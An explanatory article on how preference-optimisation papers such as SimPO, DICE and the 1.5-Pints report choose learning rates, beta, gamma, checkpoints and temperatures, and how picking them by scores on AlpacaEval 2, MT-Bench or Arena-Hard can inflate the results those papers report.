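# Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench in preference-optimisation papers

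## What do preference-optimisation papers compare, and what must be chosen before they can report a score?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, so that it learns to favour the preferred kind. It starts from a model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to imitate good answers. This starting point is called the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO. Researchers have since proposed many variants, such as IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, that change DPO's loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

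In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than ten DPO variants and remarked that each is claimed to outperform DPO. To support such a claim, researchers usually train DPO and the new method from the same SFT model on the same pairs, have another language model grade the responses to a fixed list of prompts, and report both scores. But each score is for one trained model, and a method produces different models under different settings, so someone has to choose which model will represent the method.

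### From one preference pair to a loss

A preference pair has three parts: a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. People can choose the winner, but papers often use a model instead. For part of its experiments, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) sampled five responses to each prompt from the SFT model, scored them with a ranking model called PairRM, and used the highest-scoring response as $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring as $y_l$.

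The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses such pairs to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. It then trains the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly training penalises that movement.

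DPO removes the separate reward model by algebra. The objective above has a known optimum, in which the best model's probabilities are the reference model's, multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of that best model, $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

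$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopelessly expensive. Fortunately nobody needs it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both. It cancels. Putting the model in training in the place of the optimum leaves the DPO loss. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, that is, how much more probable the model in training makes it than the reference does:

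$$h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss on one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big),$$

and training drives down its average over the whole dataset of pairs. $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$ on every pair. Each update then pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down. It pushes hardest on pairs where the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, still ranks the loser above the winner.

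SimPO keeps the logistic form and changes what goes inside it. Meng and colleagues object that DPO's reward is a ratio to a reference model, while no reference model takes part when the trained model writes its answers. In their DPO runs only about half of the training pairs ended up with a higher average log-likelihood for the winner than for the loser. So they use the average log-likelihood itself, multiplied by beta, as the reward. With $m_\theta(y)$ for that average, the loss on one pair is

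$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(y_w) - m_\theta(y_l)\,] - \gamma\big), \qquad m_\theta(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

$|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes. The formula no longer includes the reference model. The new term gamma ($\gamma$) is a target margin, the amount by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's.

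### What the learning rate, beta and gamma do

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model's weights. If it is too small, the model barely changes, and if it is too large, the model can lose existing abilities. Meng and colleagues found that the best value differs between methods and strongly affects benchmark scores, so they searched four values, from 3e-7 to 1e-6, for each method separately. SimPO's loss has no penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, and Meng and colleagues list a small learning rate among the things that limit this drift in practice.

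Beta in DPO comes from the KL penalty, and a larger beta keeps the model closer to its reference. The best value depends on the reference. Meng and colleagues got better win rates with a smaller beta when they started from a Mistral-7B model they had fine-tuned themselves, and they suggest that staying close to a weak reference has little benefit. When they started from the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a beta as large as 10 gave good results.

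Beta appears in the same place in the SimPO and DPO formulas, but it multiplies quantities on different scales. DPO multiplies it by a log-ratio summed over the whole response, while SimPO multiplies it by a log-probability per token. Suppose that, after some DPO training, the winner's log-probability has risen by 10 relative to the reference and the loser's has fallen by 5. With a beta of 0.1, the term inside the logistic function is 1.5, and the model gives the correct ordering a probability of about 0.82. With a beta of 2.0, the term is 30, and the pair's weight in the gradient drops to roughly one ten-trillionth.

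In SimPO, if the winner has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the loser −1.1, the gap is 0.3, and a beta of 2.0 turns it into a reward difference of 0.6. A beta of 0.1 would turn it into only 0.03, and reaching a margin of 1.0 would then take an unrealistically large gap of 10 per token. Zhao and colleagues show where the mismatch between DPO's and SimPO's betas comes from by writing out an intermediate loss, which is DPO with each log-ratio divided by the length of its response. That division alone rescales beta by a factor of the response length, often in the hundreds, even with the reference model still in place. This is why Meng and colleagues searched DPO's beta over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and SimPO's over 2.0 and 2.5. A paper that gave both methods the same beta would put one of them at a severe disadvantage.

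As Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's margin term, gamma, the model ranked more held-out preference pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. Setting gamma to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate by 4.7 points in their Mistral-Base setting (21.5% to 16.8%) and by only 1.2 points in Mistral-Instruct. The margin's role is open to argument. Zhao and colleagues added the same margin to DPO, which uses a reference model, and performance fell steadily as the margin grew. They interpret SimPO's gamma as a crude substitute for the missing reference model.

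Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as needing no significant hyperparameter tuning. A year later, Meng and colleagues called tuning crucial for all the offline methods they tried, including DPO. Their final SimPO runs support this, since each of the four settings used a different combination of learning rate, beta and gamma. They generally advise a gamma between 0.5 and 1.5, but the two Mistral settings use 1.6 and 0.3.

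### The three judge benchmarks

Once there is a trained model, it needs a score. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so these papers rely on judge benchmarks: fixed sets of prompts on which a strong language model grades or compares the responses. Three of them recur, and this is how Meng and colleagues ran them:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Compared with | Judge | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
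| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw and length-controlled win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | Nothing (each answer graded alone) | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Average rating from 1 to 10 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |

MT-Bench is the oldest of these benchmarks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* because scores on standard multiple-choice tests did not separate chatbots that people liked from their base models. It has ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding, and every question has a follow-up turn. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues also warned that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between models, such as those between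 the models that preference-optimisation papers compare. In the Llama-3-Instruct experiments of Meng and colleagues, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the SFT model and all nine methods scored between 6.7 and 7.0 on MT-Bench, while their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.0% to 44.7%.

AlpacaEval takes its 805 instructions from a set meant to resemble what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. For each instruction, the judge compares the new model's response with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimates the probability that the new model's is better. The raw win rate is the average of those probabilities. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), AlpacaEval's creators designed it as a metric to use while developing a model, and it later became a public leaderboard.

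The leaderboard exposed a weakness for long answers. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and its raw win rate against its own normal responses was 22.9%; told to give as much detail as possible, it reached 64.3%. Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would have been at equal length. For each model they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. With the constant baseline folded into the coefficients, it reads

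$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\left(a + c \tanh\left(\Delta\ell / s\right) + k\, d_x\right),$$

where $a$ stands for the model's general quality, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between its response and the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. The coefficients $c$ and $k$ describe how the model's chances vary with length and difficulty. Deleting the length term and averaging the remaining prediction over all 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. After the correction, the swing between concise and verbose GPT-4 Turbo shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

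Open models that had gone through preference training fell the most in rank. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the hypothesis that these models had been exploiting the length bias, since AlpacaEval is a tempting target to optimise.

The choice between raw and length-controlled win rate can change which method wins. In Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Instruct setting, a variant called CPO beats DPO on raw win rate, 28.8% to 24.9%, but loses to it on length-controlled win rate, 23.8% to 26.8%. CPO also beats SimPO on Arena-Hard, which has no length correction in the version they used. They report that CPO's responses are on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

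Arena-Hard's stated purpose comes closest to what these papers need. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) designed it, in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, to separate models of similar quality, such as different checkpoints from one training run. They grouped 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, and drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring clusters. The judge compares each response with GPT-4-0314's in both orders, because judges tend to favour the answer that comes first, so evaluating a model on the 500 prompts takes 1,000 judgements. Among 20 leading models, the confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% on MT-Bench. However, those models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama-2-70B, and a DPO model and a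 SimPO model trained from the same starting model are probably much closer in quality.

All three benchmarks are still in use, though they are old by the field's standards. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (March 2026) tested a change to the optimiser that counters a side effect of DPO, in which preferred responses lose probability along with rejected ones. On Mistral-7B, they report that the change raises DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.08% to 13.90%, its Arena-Hard v0.1 score from 19.0% to 23.1% and its MT-Bench score from 5.49 to 5.79.

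Scores like these are hard to compare between papers. Meng and colleagues also trained a Mistral-7B model with DPO on much the same data, but got 10.4% on Arena-Hard where Luo and colleagues got 19.0%. The most likely reason is that Luo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, although the two training runs also differed. Comparisons within one paper are safer, provided the researchers chose their models fairly.

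### What is left to choose, and on which data

A configuration is one full set of hyperparameter values for a training run: learning rate, beta, batch size, number of passes over the data, and any hyperparameters the variant adds, such as SimPO's gamma. Three values of beta and four learning rates alone give twelve possible DPO configurations. Researchers can reduce the number by using the same values of some hyperparameters for every method. Meng and colleagues tried three batch sizes and one to three passes in preliminary runs, then fixed a batch size of 128 and a single pass for all methods.

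Each run also yields more than one candidate model, because training software can save a copy, called a checkpoint, at any point. The last checkpoint may not score best.

Researchers must also choose how to decode, which means turning the model's probabilities into text. The main setting is the temperature. At zero the model always takes the most probable next token, and higher values add randomness. For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues used 0.7, 0.5 or 0.9 depending on the starting model. They found the value for Llama-3-Base by trying five temperatures with DPO, then used it for every other method. They ran Arena-Hard without randomness, and MT-Bench specifies a temperature for each category of question. Luo and colleagues used each benchmark's default generation settings.

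The random seed is the least visible choice. It fixes the order of the training data and, at temperatures above zero, the sampled responses, so two runs that differ only in their seed can get different scores. Meng and colleagues do not list it among the settings they searched. But a researcher who trains with five seeds and reports the best result has made a selection, just as if they had tried five learning rates.

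Researchers need a score to make each of these choices, and machine learning usually divides data according to how it is used. Training data changes the weights. A selection set, which many papers call a validation or development set, does not change the weights, but researchers use its scores to choose the configuration and checkpoint. The test set should be used for neither purpose. Its prompts represent all the prompts that the model might meet, and they can do so without bias only if they were not used to choose the model. Picking the best of twenty models by their scores on 805 prompts lets those prompts influence the result, even if the model never trained on them.

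Researchers can set aside some preference pairs and measure the loss or ranking accuracy on them. The judge benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard v0.1, however, each come as one fixed set of prompts, with no official part reserved for tuning. MT-Bench, with 80 questions, is hardly large enough to split. The pipeline behind Arena-Hard can generate more sets, and Li and colleagues made a second one from a different collection of conversations, but v0.1 contains only its 500 prompts. Researchers who want to tune on judge scores therefore have to find or build their own selection set, though some tune on the benchmark they report instead.

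## How do published papers choose their hyperparameters and checkpoints?

Researchers usually describe their tuning in a few lines of an appendix. Each choice they describe falls into one of four groups: they picked the value by its score on the benchmark they report, picked it by a score on other data, took it from earlier work, or listed the values they tried without giving a criterion. Sorting choices makes more sense than sorting papers, because the same researchers may copy a temperature, tune beta on AlpacaEval 2 and give no reason for their learning rate.

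The examples in this section come from three 2024 papers. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (Tan and Wang, 2024) describes a language model with 1.57 billion parameters, trained in about nine days with DPO as the last stage. It does not propose a DPO variant, but it reports the MT-Bench score of every DPO checkpoint that Tan and Wang chose from. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, which samples new responses from a model already trained with DPO, ranks them by the model's own implicit reward and runs DPO again on the resulting pairs.

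| Paper | Year | What the researchers chose | Values tried | Stated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Wang | 2024 | DPO checkpoint | Epochs 1 to 5 | MT-Bench score |
| Tan and Wang | 2024 | Repetition penalty | 1.0, 1.3 | MT-Bench score |
| Tan and Wang | 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning checkpoint | Epochs 1 to 5 | Not stated |
| Chen and colleagues | 2024 | Beta | 0.01, 0.1 | AlpacaEval 2 score |
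| Chen and colleagues | 2024 | Share of old preference pairs in the new training data | 0 to 1.0, in steps of 0.25 (plus 0.1 for Llama 3) | AlpacaEval 2 score |
| Chen and colleagues | 2024 | Length penalty when ranking responses | Automatic search | Equal average length of winners and losers in the new pairs |
| Meng and colleagues | 2024 | Learning rate, for each method | 3e-7, 5e-7, 6e-7, 1e-6 | Not stated |
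| Meng and colleagues | 2024 | Hyperparameters of each loss | Listed by method below | Not stated |
| Meng and colleagues | 2024 | Batch size; number of epochs | 32, 64, 128; 1, 2, 3 | Not stated |
| Meng and colleagues | 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 temperature, Mistral | None | Copied from two earlier models |
| Meng and colleagues | 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 temperature, Llama 3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | Not stated |

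Three papers are too few to show how common any of these practices is. "Not stated" doesn't indicate whether the researchers tuned on the benchmark.

The length penalty in DICE is the only choice in the table based on other data. Chen and colleagues set it using only the training pairs, without a judge.

### Five epochs scored on MT-Bench

Tan and Wang ran DPO for five epochs (passes through the training data) on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and scored the checkpoint from each epoch on MT-Bench. They did this for two versions of the model, one that can take in about 2,000 tokens and one that can take in about 16,000.

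| Version | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 3.67 | **3.73** | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.61 |
| 16K | 3.12 | 3.10 | 3.16 | **3.40** | 3.30 |

The reported scores for the two models, 3.73 and 3.40, are the highest in each row. The published results therefore come from the same 80 questions used to choose the checkpoints.

The 2K version scored lowest after epoch 4, when the 16K version scored highest. If extra DPO training steadily helped or steadily hurt, the two rows would probably look more alike. Some of the variation is probably noise, but we can't tell how much from one run per version. The best checkpoint is 0.12 points above the average of the five for the 2K version and 0.18 points above it for the 16K version. These gaps do not measure selection bias, because some checkpoints may really be better than others.

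Differences this small still affect the comparison with other models. Tan and Wang say that 1.5-Pints outperforms Apple's OpenELM (3.34) and Microsoft's Phi-1.5 (3.33). The 2K version does so at every epoch, but the 16K version does so only at epoch 4 and scores below both models at every other epoch. Their full results also include TinyLlama, a model of similar size that scores 3.72, though their abstract makes no claim about it. The 2K version beats TinyLlama by 0.01 at epoch 2 and scores below it at the other four epochs.

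Tan and Wang also used the same questions to choose the repetition penalty, a decoding setting that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already produced. They ran nearly every model at both 1.0, which turns the penalty off, and 1.3, and reported the higher score. The 2K version scored 2.52 without the penalty and 3.73 with it, a difference about four times as large as the spread across its five epochs. Phi-1.5's score fell from 3.33 without the penalty to 1.13 with it. If the penalty had been off for every model, Phi-1.5 would have won by a clear margin.

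Taking the better of two penalties for each model seems reasonable, since a fixed value would have badly hurt one model or another, and Tan and Wang at least applied the same rule to competitors. But they chose among five checkpoints only for their own models and took the others as released. They also compared epochs only at a penalty of 1.3, so a different epoch might have scored best with the penalty off.

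Tan and Wang write that, before this, they had also curated their fine-tuning and preference data by hand to maximise performance on MT-Bench. They used the benchmark directly to choose the checkpoint, but for the data they describe reading samples and looking for clear, well-elaborated answers, and do not mention scoring candidate datasets on MT-Bench.

Methods that train in rounds involve a similar choice about when to stop. Chen and colleagues report two rounds of DICE in their main results. In an appendix they add a third round, in which the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 20.71% to 14.02% for a Mistral-based model and from 27.55% to 20.61% for a Llama 3 model. Their headline figures therefore come from the best round. They discuss the drop among the method's limitations but do not say it is why they stopped at two. They also report the scores after each round for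 DICE and its competitors, so a reader can see where each one peaked.

### How Meng and colleagues tuned SimPO and its rivals

Meng and colleagues begin their account of tuning by saying that earlier researchers may have underestimated how much careful tuning matters, and that this may have made their baselines weaker than necessary. They name no paper. They also did not test the claim directly, which would involve retuning the DPO baseline from an earlier paper on the same model and data, then checking whether the new method's lead shrinks.

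Their evidence is indirect. After they had tuned every method, R-DPO was the only one of the seven other variants to beat plain DPO on length-controlled win rate, and it did so in three of the four settings. This could mean that earlier comparisons had not tuned DPO enough, or that the variants' advantages did not carry over to these models and this data.

For each method they searched the four learning rates and the following values:

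| Method | Values searched | What the hyperparameter does |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | λ: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 10.0 | Weights a term that imitates the winning response |
| SLiC-HF | λ: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 10.0; margin: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | Weights the imitation term; sets the lead the winner needs |
| DPO | Beta: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | Scales the log-ratios |
| IPO | τ: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | Sets a target gap of 1/(2τ) between the log-ratios |
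| CPO | Beta: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 (λ fixed at 1.0) | Scales the log-probabilities |
| KTO | Beta: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 (two weights fixed at 1.0) | Scales the log-ratios |
| ORPO | λ: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | Weights the preference term |
| R-DPO | α: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0; beta: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | Sets the length penalty; scales the log-ratios |
| SimPO | Beta: 2.0, 2.5; gamma: 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | Scales the average log-probabilities; sets the margin |

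A hyperparameter value has to be reused with its original formula, because the formula determines what a larger or smaller value does. In RRHF, a larger λ means more imitation of the winning response, while in ORPO it means more weight on the preference between the two responses. In IPO, a smaller τ sets a larger target gap, which is 50 when τ is 0.01 and 0.5 when τ is 1.0.

Meng and colleagues took some care with the rival methods. They thank one of KTO's authors for advice on training KTO models and the first author of CPO for helping to verify their CPO runs. ORPO can train directly from a base model, but they started it from the same SFT models as the other methods because this gave better results. But they used the Adam optimiser for every method, although the KTO paper had used RMSProp.

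They write that they tuned every baseline thoroughly and "report the best performance", but they do not say which measure they used to decide what was best. Their main results contain five scores per model: two win rates on AlpacaEval 2, one on Arena-Hard, and MT-Bench ratings from two judges. They also measured accuracy on held-out preference pairs. In their analysis they plotted the AlpacaEval 2 win rate against several values of beta and gamma, so they had benchmark scores for more than one configuration, but this does not show that they used those scores to choose one.

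Their appendix also leaves open whether they ran every combination of the listed values. It gives the winning values for SimPO but not for the other methods:

| Setting | Beta | Gamma | Gamma ÷ beta | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3e-7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5e-7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6e-7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1e-6 |
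| Llama-3-Instruct, second version | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1e-6 |

The column with the ratio is an addition that makes the settings comparable. Taking beta outside the bracket in SimPO's loss gives

$$\beta\left(\,[\,m_\theta(y_w) - m_\theta(y_l)\,] - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\right),$$

so gamma divided by beta is the gap per token at which the winner reaches its margin. In Mistral-Base this is 0.80, which means that the winner's tokens must be, on a geometric average, about 2.2 times as probable as the loser's. In Mistral-Instruct a factor of 1.13 is enough. These are very different demands.

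Several of the selected values are the lowest or highest tried, so better ones may lie outside the range searched. Mistral-Base uses the lowest learning rate and the highest gamma, Mistral-Instruct the lowest gamma, and Llama-3-Instruct the highest learning rate. For the second version of the Llama-3-Instruct experiments, in which a stronger reward model labelled the pairs, Meng and colleagues used a beta of 10 and a gamma of 3, both far outside the ranges they had listed. They do not explain how they chose these values or say whether they also widened the search for the other methods.

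### Where the three temperatures came from

Meng and colleagues copied two of their three AlpacaEval 2 temperatures from earlier models. For Mistral-Base, they used 0.7, the value in AlpacaEval's public configuration file for Zephyr-7B-beta, a DPO-trained Mistral model whose training pipeline they also followed. For Mistral-Instruct, they used 0.5, the value from a model by the company Snorkel AI, whose method of generating preference pairs they also adopted.

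They chose 0.9 for Llama 3 from their own search with DPO, where it was the highest value they tried. They also used it for Llama-3-Instruct. They do not say which score they used to choose it.

The best temperature can depend on the method, so using the same one for every method may favour some over others. Training changes how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and Meng and colleagues observed that a larger gamma in SimPO lowers the average log-likelihood of winning responses. A model with a flatter distribution produces more random text at the same temperature, so it may do better at a lower one. In the Llama-3-Base setting, the temperature was fitted to DPO and not to SimPO. If this affected their comparison, it probably helped DPO. The same advantage over KTO or IPO would make those methods look somewhat worse than they are.

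### A learning rate that is best on one benchmark and worst on another

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users told them that the models had become worse at other things, such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They investigated by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
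|---|---|---|---|
| No SimPO training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4e-7 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5e-7 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 1e-6 (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

AlpacaEval 2 ranks the three learning rates in the opposite order to the other two tests. A researcher tuning on AlpacaEval 2 would choose 1e-6 and score about 20 points lower on GSM8K than with 5e-7. Meng and colleagues had carried 1e-6 over from their first Llama-3-Instruct runs and made the comparison only after the complaints, so there is no sign that they chose the rate from this table. Still, readers can miss a trade-off this large when a paper doesn't name its selection criterion. At 5e-7, SimPO's 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2 would also have been below DPO's 48.2% in the same setting.

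The trade-off did not appear when SimPO was used to train Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. At learning rates of 6e-7, 8e-7 and 1e-6, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 stayed between 71.0% and 72.4%, and the GSM8K score stayed within one point. The released model, trained at 8e-7, had the best score of the three on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The SimPO paper reports that this stage of the work "relied solely on automated metrics", again without naming them.

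### What travels with a copied setting

The easiest way to choose hyperparameters is to copy them from earlier work. Tan and Wang took their pretraining settings from two other small models, TinyLlama and StableLM. For supervised fine-tuning, they used settings from the Alignment Handbook, Hugging Face's public collection of training recipes, and they also followed its approach to DPO. Meng and colleagues built their experiments on the handbook's code, and they encourage other researchers to adopt their four experimental settings to make comparisons fairer.

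Shared settings remove one source of differences between papers, but a copied value may have been chosen using the same benchmark that the later paper reports. Suppose one research group picks a temperature by its AlpacaEval 2 score, and a second group copies it. The second group can truthfully write that it tuned nothing on AlpacaEval 2, although those 805 prompts have already influenced its result. If the first group never said how it chose the temperature, readers of the second paper cannot find out about this influence.

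Tuning in one paper can also affect the results of a later paper that starts from its model. Chen and colleagues started DICE from the Llama 3 DPO model that Meng and colleagues had trained in the Llama-3-Base setting of the SimPO paper, and they took that model's AlpacaEval 2 scores from the same paper. The model came out of the search over learning rates and betas described above, with a temperature fitted to this combination of model and method. If AlpacaEval 2 guided the search, the starting score of 18.20% is probably a little too high, and the 9.35 points that DICE gained on it are a little too low. The size of the error is unknown because we don't know which criterion the search used.

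A copied range can also miss the values at which a method works. For R-DPO's length penalty, Chen and colleagues searched 0.02 and 0.05, which they describe as the values suggested in the paper that introduced it. Meng and colleagues searched four values from 0.05 to 1.0. If both papers scale the penalty in the same way, only the smallest of those four was among the suggested values. R-DPO was still among Meng and colleagues' strongest baselines, but a lower range might have made it stronger.

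SimPO's recommended values are easy to misuse for a similar reason. SimPO recommends a gamma of 0.5 to 1.5 with a beta of 2.0 to 2.5. Using that gamma with the later beta of 10 would set a target gap of only 0.05 to 0.15 per token, while SimPO's own run with that beta used 0.30.

### Taking the hyperparameters out of the loss

In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods need an extensive hyperparameter search to perform well, which is a problem because even a single training run on a large model is expensive. As evidence, they plot SimPO's MT-Bench score against gamma for several models and describe the results as highly sensitive and unstable. Part of this instability may come from the benchmark, because Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and attributed the small differences between them to randomness.

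Their remedy is a loss with nothing to set. With $m_\theta(y)$ again for the average log-probability per token, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -\exp\big(m_\theta(y_w)\big) + \exp\big(m_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

Each exponential is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to a response's tokens. This equals the inverse of the response's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the winner and −1.1 for the loser, the two means are about 0.45 and 0.33, and the loss is −0.12. Training lowers the loss by raising the winner's mean and reducing the loser's. Xiao and colleagues report that training with this loss beats earlier methods by up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.

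SimPER's loss could include a beta that multiplies each average log-probability. Leaving it out fixes that factor at 1 for every model, which avoids a search, but 1 may not be a good value for all of them. Researchers who use SimPER still have to choose a learning rate, a batch size and a number of epochs, and then a checkpoint and a temperature before they can report a score.

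## How much does choosing on the reported benchmark inflate a score?

Suppose researchers train ten models with different configurations, score them all on AlpacaEval 2 and report the best score. That score is probably inflated by luck, because each score depends partly on which 805 prompts are in the benchmark and which answers the model happened to sample. The chosen model would tend to score a little lower on 805 new prompts of the same kind, and the expected drop is the selection bias.

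The winning configuration may also suit GPT-4 Turbo's preferences as a judge, or the kind of request in AlpacaEval. The gain would then be real, in that the model would keep its score on new prompts of the same kind with the same judge, but it may disappear with human readers, another judge or harder prompts. Adding more prompts of the same kind reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for how well a model suits one judge.

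### The best of k equally good configurations

Luck is the easier of the two to calculate. Take $k$ configurations that are equally good, so that each has the same expected score $\mu$ over all prompts of the benchmark's kind. The observed score of configuration $i$ is

$$X_i = \mu + s\left(\sqrt{r}\,C + \sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i\right),$$

where $C$ and all the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each score has an error with standard deviation $s$, and the errors of any two configurations have correlation $r$. The correlation arises because all the models answer the same prompts. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy prompts, every score rises, and $C$ stands for this shared part of the error.

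The shared part cannot affect which configuration wins, and its average is zero. The winner is the configuration with the largest $Z_i$, so on average the winning score exceeds $\mu$ by

$$\text{selection bias} = s\,\sqrt{1-r}\;E(k),$$

where $E(k)$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. A search ten times as large, with 100 candidates instead of ten, therefore raises the bias by only about 60%.

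If the judge declares a win or a loss on each of $n$ prompts, a win rate $p$ has a binomial standard error of $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a win rate of 25% on 805 prompts, $s$ is about 1.5 percentage points. Ten candidates with independent errors then give a bias of 1.5 × 1.54, or about 2.3 points. With $r = 0.5$, the bias is about 1.6 points.

MT-Bench uses ratings instead of wins, so its standard error depends on how much a model's ratings vary from question to question. If their standard deviation is 2 points on the ten-point scale, the standard error over 80 questions is $2/\sqrt{80} \approx 0.22$ points.

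| Benchmark | Prompts | Standard error of one score | Bias with ten candidates, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, at a 25% win rate | 805 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1, at a 25% win rate | 500 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| MT-Bench, with the assumed spread | 80 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The binomial figure is an upper bound for AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, because the judge gives probabilities, which vary less than outright wins and losses with the same average. It is only a rough guide for the length-controlled win rate, which comes from a fitted regression, and for Arena-Hard, where the judge can call a tie and sees each pair of answers twice.

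These biases are as large as some of the differences papers report. On MT-Bench, a bias of 0.24 would equal most of the gap between Meng and colleagues' lowest and highest Llama-3-Instruct scores.

### How closely the candidates' errors move together

There is some support for $r = 0.5$. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models question by question. For models of similar accuracy, the variance of the difference between their scores on a question was usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. If both scores have variance $v$, the variance of their difference is $2v(1-r)$. Setting this equal to $v$ gives $r = 0.5$. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the result may not hold for text scored by a judge.

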